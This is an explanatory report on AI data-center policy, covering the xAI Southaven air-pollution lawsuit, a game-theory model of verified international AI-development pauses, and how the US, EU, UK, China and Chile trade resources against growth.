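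In June the US Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. It argued that the federal government decides how to enforce the Clean Air Act, and that the availability of Grok, xAI's model, was "a matter of paramount national security", according to the Mississippi Free Press' *Trump Administration Backs xAI in Southaven Air Pollution Lawsuit*. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, declared that the government version of Grok gave the military critical support and had played a part in attacks on Iran. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, warned of economic disruption and pointed to xAI's $20 billion investment in the state, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). In July the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, Lee Zeldin, joined the motion, according to Kanu and Wittenberg's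 *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (2026).

ABC News' *DOJ seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit against xAI data center* reported that Laura Thoms of Earthjustice called the government's move a "desperate attempt to protect wealthy tech companies".

The court has sided with the NAACP so far. On October 19, Judge Debra Brown ruled that the government could join the case but had no right to end it on its own, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). On October 30, she refused xAI's request to dismiss the case and held that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources. The case can now proceed, but neither ruling ordered xAI to turn off the turbines or decided how much weight to give national security.

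The security claim seems stronger for training Grok than for running it. Stanley warned about hindering xAI's efforts to improve the model, which may require a very large site. Answering the military's requests takes far less compute, and xAI had enough compute elsewhere to lease its Colossus 1 campus to Anthropic. Stanley also counted Grok among only four frontier models, so the military has some alternatives, though few.

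The plaintiffs asked for pollution controls as well as a shutdown. If xAI can fit controls to a few turbines at a time, Colossus 2 can keep most of its power while the air gets cleaner. National security is a good reason to give a site priority for equipment or more time to comply, but a weak reason to let it pollute indefinitely, especially when the people breathing the air had no say in the decision.

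### If rivals limited themselves together

The third premise, that rivals won't limit themselves, is plausible when each country acts alone. Chinese provinces are planning enormous sites, although Trivium notes that Beijing has repeatedly warned officials against wasteful building. But rivals have agreed to limits before. The United States and the Soviet Union limited nuclear arms, and nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

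*Agreements Have a Clock* examines whether two countries could agree to stop improving AI while continuing safety research. Each would prefer a joint pause to a race, but each would do better still by advancing secretly while the other waited. The paper gives these outcomes illustrative values:

| Outcome for one country | Value |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the other does not respond | 3.2 |
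| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

Inspectors can deter cheating without catching every cheater. If they discover a secret program in time, the other country restarts its research, and the cheater ends up in a race, which is worth 1.0 to it. In this example a 32% chance of discovery is enough, because cheating is then worth about 2.5 on average (68% of 3.2 plus 32% of 1.0), the same as pausing honestly.

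Inspectors have to discover a secret program before the follower catches up. If the program starts when the pause does, they have 12 months. Neither country's models improve during the pause, so the visible gap stays the same, but both countries keep adding chips. The example assumes that compute doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year under the square-root rule. A secret program that starts later therefore takes less time to catch up, and inspectors need to look harder to have the same chance of finding it in time.

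| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Monitoring needed (expected discoveries of a secret program per month) | Worth the cost to both countries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | No |

In the paper's model, a joint pause leaves each country 1.5 better off than a race, so neither will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. At the paper's assumed cost, the limit is about 0.056 discoveries a month, and the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it, the agreement lasts 25.5 months.

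If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. If both countries also stopped adding compute, the follower's catch-up time would not shrink at all. Limits on data centers therefore have a strategic use that the original argument leaves out, since a joint cap on construction would make a pause on research easier to enforce. Such a cap would be fairly easy to check, because analysts can already count buildings and cooling equipment from space. Chips hidden in ordinary buildings and upgrades inside known sites would be harder to find.

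An agreement is also easier when the leader has much more compute than the follower. If the two had equal compute, a follower six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would hold at the baseline cost of monitoring. China's shortage of chips therefore gives the United States a reason to negotiate early. It may give China a reason to wait, unless China fears the risks of the race enough to accept a pause while it is behind.

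Gan presents the dates as illustrations because there is no evidence on how much countries value survival or control. The model also leaves out the risk that inspectors may learn military secrets, which has defeated many arms control proposals. And it treats a follower's catching up as decisive in itself, even though in the main example the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first after restarting. If a temporary lead mattered less than the model assumes, cheating would be less tempting and a pause could last longer. Even on the paper's own assumptions, a joint pause is only one possible outcome, because two countries that each expect the other to race will still race.

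## How national governments have weighed resources against growth

Most governments decide how much electricity, water and clean air to give up for growth and strategic position without waiting for rival countries to decide. Weighing resources against these gains means naming both, estimating the size of each and letting the result change a decision. Politicians' speeches about data centers usually only name them.

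The value officials put on environmental damage can determine how they weigh it against growth. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put the damage from each tonne of carbon dioxide at about $190. At that value, the 100-megawatt example site does about $43 million of damage a year on the gas-heavy grid, roughly what it pays for its electricity. In January 2025 President Trump told the EPA to consider dropping such estimates from federal decisions. An official who values the damage at zero has no reason to ask for cleaner power.

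Governments have dealt with the conflict in four ways:

- They set resource concerns aside for speed, by shortening reviews and loosening rules.
- They allow building under conditions, such as new clean power or an efficiency standard.
- They steer building to places with spare electricity, water or land.
- They stop to study the costs before approving more.

A government can do several of these at once. It can also move quickly after honestly weighing the costs, if officials estimated them and found them small. But officials have not weighed the costs if they left them out of the decision, or if no estimate could have changed it.

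### The United States: from clean power to speed

American policy changed within about six months in 2025. Six days before leaving office, President Joe Biden signed an executive order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (White House, 2025). He gave national security and economic competitiveness as reasons to build quickly, but he also wanted developers to match new data centers with new clean power and avoid raising anyone's energy costs. The Defense and Energy Departments were each to look for at least three federal sites to lease for the most advanced AI data centers. They were to favor places that had no persistent air quality violations and where the cancer risk from air pollution was no higher than the national average.

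Biden's order came close to weighing resources against growth, because it named local burdens and let them affect the choice of sites. But the detailed site criteria applied to federal land, and most developers build on private land.

In July 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order and signed his own, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). He justified it by citing the need for American leadership in technologies "essential to national security, economic prosperity, and scientific leadership". It covers AI data centers that add more than 100 megawatts of demand or cost at least $500 million, and the power plants, power lines and chip factories that supply them. Cabinet secretaries can add other projects. Trump told agencies to offer federal land, financial support and faster permits. The order does not mention household bills, carbon or how much water data centers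 use.

It also narrows the main federal environmental review, which the National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to complete before they take a major action. Trump asked for new "categorical exclusions", which let agencies skip the detailed review for types of project that normally do little harm. He also told agencies to presume that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not trigger a review. The owner of the $3.2 billion example site could therefore receive almost $1.6 billion in federal loans without a review, unless another federal decision required one.

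The order was part of America's AI Action Plan, also from July 2025, which EPA summarizes as resting on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Data Center Frontier's *America's AI Action Plan* describes the order as carrying out the infrastructure part. In the plan, the White House promised to "reject radical climate dogma and bureaucratic red tape" and warned that China had expanded its grid while America's stagnated. The White House thus treated delay as harmful and concern about carbon as an obstacle.

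The order has had less practical effect than its wording suggests. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, notes that the order does not override state permits, zoning or utility rules. It also does little to shorten the long wait for a grid connection. A developer with fast federal permits can still fail to get county approval or a substation.

### Why the EPA set no national standards

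On June 10, 2026, EPA head Lee Zeldin announced that the agency would not issue national environmental requirements or recommendations for data centers. He accepted that some technologies cut air pollution and water use, but said states and communities know best what works for them (Guillén, 2026, *EPA won't set nationwide standards for data centers*). He pointed to regional differences in water, energy infrastructure and air quality (NGWA, 2026, *EPA announces it won't set nationwide standards for data centers*).

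This is a good argument against a single national limit on water. A ban on evaporative cooling that makes sense in Las Vegas would waste electricity beside the Columbia River. The argument is weaker against recommendations, because a county could ignore them and they would help most in counties that have never reviewed a data center and have no engineers on staff. It is weakest for air pollution that drifts into another state, because the people breathing it cannot vote for the officials who approved the site.

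Federal pollution law still applies to data centers. Crowell & Moring's *EPA Hands Over AI Data Center Regulation to States and Communities* (2026), a law firm's client alert, says that Zeldin's decision does not suspend any existing obligations. It predicts that environmental groups will sue operators more often under the Clean Air and Clean Water Acts. The NAACP's case against xAI is one such suit.

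But the EPA has also been loosening those federal rules:

- In May 2025 it issued guidance that certain emergency engines can run for up to 50 hours a year outside emergencies to support the grid.
- In January 2026 it greatly weakened limits on nitrogen oxides from new gas-fired plants, according to Reilly (2026), in *EPA scales back power plant standards amid AI push*.
- In May 2026 it proposed letting developers build parts of a site that emit nothing before they have a major air permit.
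- It declared that power plants serving only data centers, with no sales to the grid, are exempt from the acid rain program, according to E&E News' *EPA excuses data centers from acid rain regs*.

The 50 hours can matter to neighbors. If the example site ran entirely on uncontrolled diesel generators for that long, it would emit about 60 tonnes of nitrogen oxides, as much as gas plants would emit supplying it for three months. Unless developers build coal plants, the acid rain exemption probably matters less, because gas contains little sulfur.

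Zeldin's deference to local knowledge explains only part of the policy. States can adopt stricter rules than the federal ones, but if a state doesn't, towns downwind of it have less federal protection than before.

The federal Clean Water Act governs what a site discharges, not how much water it consumes, and few states have filled that gap. Anderson and Stellato found many state bills on data centers' water use in 2025 and 2026, but legislatures passed few of them, and governors vetoed some of those. Idaho enacted a law that treats data centers' water use as conflicting with the local public interest when officials assign new water rights. Its effect may be small, because many data centers buy water from cities that already hold the rights.

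Federal officials prefer to encourage resource savings. In April 2026, EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin relaunched a plan to promote water reuse in the AI industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Chief Details Plan to Reuse Water to Power Data Centers* (2026).

### Household bills, the cost Washington counts

The US government has come to treat households' electricity costs differently from other resource concerns. In March 2026, the administration asked Congress in the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) to make sure that new AI data centers do not raise those costs, and to speed up federal permits so that developers could build their own power plants. The voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge is also meant to protect households from higher electricity costs. EPA (2026) reports that when Trump expanded the pledge in July, nine days after New York's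 pause, Zeldin said America must win the AI race "but not by asking working families to pay for it".

In January 2026 the administration agreed with governors in the mid-Atlantic region to bring more than $15 billion of new power plants into the PJM market, with data centers paying for them whether or not they use the power. If new plants cost $2 million to $2.5 million per megawatt, $15 billion would buy 6,000 to 7,500 megawatts, close to PJM's shortfall of about 6,520 megawatts for 2027/28. The agreement has yet to produce the plants.

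Bills probably get this treatment because of voters. *House bill would shield consumers from energy costs tied to data centers* (Datoc and Green, 2026) reports that both parties have faced anger over what a local data center will do to utility bills. Households see their bills every month, but few people know how much nitrogen oxide a turbine emits.

Efforts to keep electricity bills down can also harm other resources. The EPA said its acid rain exemption would protect ratepayers, because data centers with their own power plants would not push up grid prices. The exemption might well lower bills, but partly by relaxing pollution rules.

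### Whether Washington could override a state's pause

Trump responded to New York's data center pause within a day, calling it a "terrible decision" and telling the state to change its policy "IMMEDIATELY" (quoted in PYMNTS, *New York's First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium May Not Be the Last*). Governor Hochul refused (Stan, 2026, *Trump calls New York's data centre pause a 'terrible decision'*). On August 31, Trump wrote that communities without data centers would end up "backwards and poor" and that those that accepted them would get jobs and far lower taxes, but he gave no figures and mentioned no costs.

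A president cannot cancel a state's permit rules by demand or by executive order alone, but Congress could do so by passing a law. Federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress has broad power to regulate interstate commerce, which includes computing services sold across state lines.

So far, the administration has asked Congress not to use this power. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025), Trump ordered his advisers to draft a law overriding many state AI laws, but told them not to propose overriding state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. The March 2026 framework likewise protects state zoning powers over where AI infrastructure goes. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls this arguably the framework's most notable exception.

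The exception for data centers applies only to the draft law. It does not restrict the task force of federal lawyers that the December order created to challenge state AI laws in court. The framework also says that states should not regulate AI development. A state that paused data centers to protect its grid would therefore be in a safer legal position than one that paused them to slow AI, even if the terms were identical.

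Jones Day's *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) suggests that companies may also consider challenging moratoriums in court. They could argue that a pause burdens interstate commerce, but this claim looks weak because New York's order treats local and out-of-state developers alike and regulates only sites within the state. A developer that had spent heavily on an application might have a better case that the state changed the rules unfairly.

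If Congress wanted to act, it could use the Telecommunications Act of 1996 as a model. The act left most decisions about mobile phone towers to local governments, but barred them from prohibiting service altogether or refusing a tower because of radio emissions that met federal limits. Reason, a libertarian magazine, cites it as a precedent for protecting data centers. A similar law could let counties set noise limits and minimum distances from homes while forbidding open-ended moratoriums.

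The rule on radio emissions would be harder to copy for water. Congress could stop local governments from regulating radio emissions because a federal agency had set a safety limit for them. The EPA has declined to set a standard for data centers' water use, so Congress would first have to write one, or leave residents with no protection at any level of government.

*Reason* also argues that leaving decisions to states and towns is the industry's best hope, because data centers have become so unpopular. Developers need only enough willing places with power and land, and some local governments remain eager. In the spring of 2026 a county commission in Utah voted unanimously to advance a 40,000-acre data center project, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*. That is more than 45 times the area of the Abilene campus. If Congress took over these decisions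 to prevent pauses, a later Congress could use the same power to impose one.

This risk has grown. In June 2026 Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee that handles energy, surprised colleagues by calling for a national moratorium (Siegel and Portuondo 2026, *Data center energy bill hits speed bump*). In July he threatened to pursue one if Democrats won the House (Siegel 2026, *Pallone plots data center crackdown*). Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027. A national pause still looks unlikely before 2029, since it would need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump could veto it. The same divisions make a law overriding state pauses unlikely. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and data centers have become less popular since.

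Some Republicans want to prevent federal interference in state and local decisions about data centers. U.S. Representative Tom Barrett of Michigan drafted the *Protecting Local Control of Data Centers Act* (2026), which would forbid federal agencies to override those decisions or to make federal funding conditional on state or local governments giving up their power to make them. It would not bind a later Congress, and it does not cover federal land.

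Federal land is the administration's most practical way around a pause. Trump's July 2025 order tells the Interior, Energy and Defense Departments to offer sites, including land on military bases, where local zoning generally has much less force. But federal law still requires many polluters on federal land to get state air and water permits, and a site that needs the grid depends on state-regulated utilities. New York's pause works mainly through state environmental permits, so it would be harder to avoid this way than a county's zoning freeze.

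A pause on data centers can also cause conflict between a state and its towns. In October 2026 Umatilla, a small Oregon city, declared a state of emergency because Governor Tina Kotek had paused data center permits statewide. Heatmap's *A First-Of-Its-Kind State of Emergency* (2026) reports that the area has more than 20 data center projects operating or under development, about a fifth of the state's total. City officials said the pause put millions of dollars in tax revenue at risk and could complicate borrowing for a new police station, though the city's reserves were healthy. The council authorized the city manager to seek a remedy in court.

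### The European Union: more capacity, with efficiency rules

The European Commission wants more computing capacity in Europe and expects the new sites to be efficient. In its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, it argued that Europe lagged behind the United States and China in data center capacity, and set a goal of at least tripling Europe's capacity within five to seven years. It planned "AI gigafactories", very large computing centers with about 100,000 advanced chips each. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip and a PUE of 1.2, each gigafactory would draw about 156 megawatts, and newer chips would need more.

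The European Commission proposed giving priority to highly sustainable data centers. EU law already has reporting rules and requires sites above one megawatt to reuse their waste heat unless they can show that this is technically or economically unfeasible. The Commission had said in 2020 that data centers should be climate neutral by 2030.

These rules cover resources used per unit of computing, not total use. If Europe tripled the power of its computing equipment while the average PUE fell from 1.45 to 1.2, electricity use would still rise about 2.5-fold. The EU's emissions cap limits the carbon from that electricity, but no similar cap limits the strain on a city's grid or aquifer. The Commission has in effect judged that the extra computing is worth the extra electricity, without saying how much electricity would be too much.

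The EU has limited power over the resources that data centers use. Its treaties require unanimous agreement from member states for environmental laws that affect land use, the quantity of water available or a country's choice of energy sources. The Commission can therefore promote gigafactories and require efficiency, but Ireland and the Netherlands decide for themselves when their grids or farmland can't support more data centers. Countries that host a gigafactory will bear most of the local burden, while companies across Europe can use its computing capacity.

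Marciniak argues that EU human rights law supports stricter treatment of large operators. On this view, a company that benefits from scarce grid or water capacity can reasonably be asked to disclose its use, help pay for infrastructure and prove that its clean power would not otherwise have been generated. Households would not automatically have priority over every industrial user.

### The United Kingdom: growth zones and cheaper power in the north

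The British government has tried to speed up data center construction while steering it toward particular areas. In January 2025 it adopted the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which argues that the country needs its own computing capacity to share in AI's benefits. The plan proposed "AI growth zones", where data centers would get faster planning decisions and help with grid connections. Because developers can't use a site without electricity, the government asked for sites with at least 500 megawatts of power or a credible way to get it. It also hoped the zones would revive former industrial areas.

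Officials considered water later. The first zone, Culham in Oxfordshire, is in a region that the Environment Agency classes as seriously short of water. Thames Water plans a large reservoir nearby but does not expect to finish it until about 2040. The agency warned in 2025 that England's public water supply could fall short by about 5 billion litres a day by 2055, but it had too little information to estimate how much data centers would add. Officials who choose a site before they know its peak water use have not weighed that use against growth. Cooling without evaporation could solve much of the problem.

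Marciniak notes that scarce electricity capacity has been linked to delays in building homes in parts of London where data centers compete for the same connections.

The government has since tried to move new demand toward spare power. Scotland's wind farms often produce more than the lines to England can carry, so the grid operator pays them to switch off. In November 2025 the government announced that growth-zone data centers using this surplus would get electricity discounts from 2027, of up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland and less in northern England. The example site would save up to £17 million a year, which is small compared with the cost of building it.

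This is a fairly clear case of a government weighing resources against growth. It identified a cost of building in the crowded south, estimated the monetary value of building elsewhere, and offered developers part of that value. But it has no comparable incentive for water.

British ministers can also override local opposition in ways that an American president can't. In 2025 they approved data centers in Hertfordshire and Buckinghamshire that local councils had refused, because they judged that national need outweighed the harm to protected countryside. Planning law requires ministers to give reasons for such decisions, so they have to set out both sides, but they decide how much weight to give each.

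### China: moving computing west

China has directed where data centers are built on a larger scale than any other country. In 2022 the government launched "East Data, West Computing", a program with eight national computing hubs. Four are in or near the big cities of the east and southwest, and the others are in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou. Planners reasoned that the east had most of the demand but little spare land or energy, while the west had plenty of land and energy, including wind and solar power.

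The program divides work by how quickly users need an answer. Western hubs were to take jobs that can wait, such as storage and offline analysis, while data centers near eastern cities were to handle tasks that need fast responses, such as financial trading and video calls. Training an AI model suits the west because no user is waiting for each step. The Horinger and Ulanqab campuses are both in the Inner Mongolia hub.

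In 2023 officials set a target for the hubs to host at least 60% of the country's new computing capacity by the end of 2025, and for new data centers there to get more than 80% of their electricity from clean sources. If coal supplied the other 20%, the example site would emit about 133,000 tonnes of CO2e a year, compared with about 664,000 on coal alone. Actual emissions depend on when the clean power arrives. A site that runs overnight and buys its yearly share from solar farms still needs other power plants after dark, and Inner Mongolia burns a lot of coal.

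The targets cover water much less thoroughly, although Ningxia, Gansu and much of Inner Mongolia are dry. Cold winters reduce the need for evaporative cooling, and officials can require dry coolers. But moving a data center from a wet coastal province to a dry inland one may save scarce electricity on the coast while using scarce water inland.

Steering data centers to regions with spare power also works only if customers follow. In western China, local governments eager for investment built some data centers that attracted little work. Demand from AI developers has since given companies a stronger reason to use the region's cheap power. China could build ahead of demand because its electricity supply was growing quickly. A country whose grid is full everywhere has no such region to offer.

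### Chile: a court makes officials count the climate

A court in Chile made officials consider an effect of a planned data center that they had left out. Google won environmental approval in 2020 to build the data center in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago. It could have drawn up to 169 litres of water a second from the local aquifer during a long drought. At that rate, running constantly, it would have used 14.6 million litres a day, about 70% of what Johor has approved for all 19 of its operating data centers.

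Residents challenged the approval, and in February 2024 the Second Environmental Court partly reversed it and required the assessment to include the effects of climate change on the aquifer. Officials had compared the project's demand with the water available under past conditions, but a data center runs for decades, and less rain may refill the aquifer in the future. If an aquifer gains 100 units of water a year and existing users take 85, a site that needs 10 more would fit. If recharge then fell by 15%, existing users would use all of it, and the site would drain the aquifer.

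The court required officials to estimate the project's effect on the water properly before making a decision. It did not ban data centers or rule that the water was worth more than the investment. Later in 2024 Google said it would restart the permit process with an air-cooled design, so the requirement changed the project without an official having to refuse it.

Chile's national government still supported the industry. Its National Data Center Plan of December 2024 aimed to attract more sites while guiding them toward suitable locations and encouraging cleaner operation. The court supplied the step that the earlier approval had skipped. This kind of review depends on residents who can afford to sue and judges who can stop a project, so it protects some communities better than others.

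### What best predicts a government's choice

The table compares the national policies. "Scarce resource" means the resource that the policy treats as scarce, which is not always the one under most strain.

| Government | Aim | Main tool | Scarce resource | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, January 2025 | Lead in AI using clean power | Federal sites with conditions | Clean power | Security, competitiveness, no higher energy bills |
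| United States, since July 2025 | Build fast | Shorter reviews, looser air rules, voluntary pledge on bills | Time, then affordable power | Winning the AI race without charging households |
| European Union | At least triple capacity | Gigafactories, reporting and efficiency rules | Computing capacity and energy | Catching up with the United States and China |
| United Kingdom | Build national capacity | Growth zones, discounts near surplus wind | Grid connections | Growth and a share in AI's benefits |
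| China | Meet eastern demand | Western hubs, clean power targets | Eastern land and energy | Matching demand with western resources |
| Chile (court ruling) | Complete the assessment | Review of a permit | Groundwater | The approval had left out climate effects |

Governments tend to want data centers built where the grid has spare power. China and the United Kingdom both steer them toward power that would otherwise go unused, and Ireland restricted them when Dublin's grid was full. American federal policy does not fit this pattern well, because the federal government promotes building even though the country's largest grid, PJM, is short of power plants.

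Most national governments promote data center construction, while most American pauses on it come from local governments. National governments focus on AI's effect on growth and strategic position, and counties deal with its effect on local power and water systems. But Singapore paused construction nationally, and the small city of Umatilla declared an emergency to restart it.

Who bears the burden of data centers explains both exceptions. Singapore is a city-state, so the national government that gained from data centers also had to find the land, water and power for them. Umatilla collects the tax revenue, while some of the burden falls on electricity customers and rivers elsewhere in Oregon. The level of government matters mainly because it usually determines how much of the burden falls on the officials' own voters. The US federal government considers household bills because high bills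 anger voters in every state, and it leaves water to the states because a shortage in one county hardly affects a national election.

This explanation also does not account for why Biden required new clean power and Trump did not. They governed the same voters and the same grid within months of each other, and both promised to protect electricity bills. Carbon emissions harm people everywhere and mostly in the future, so no country's voters bear much of the harm from its own emissions. Whether officials count that harm depends more on the governing party's beliefs, or on a law or court that requires them to.
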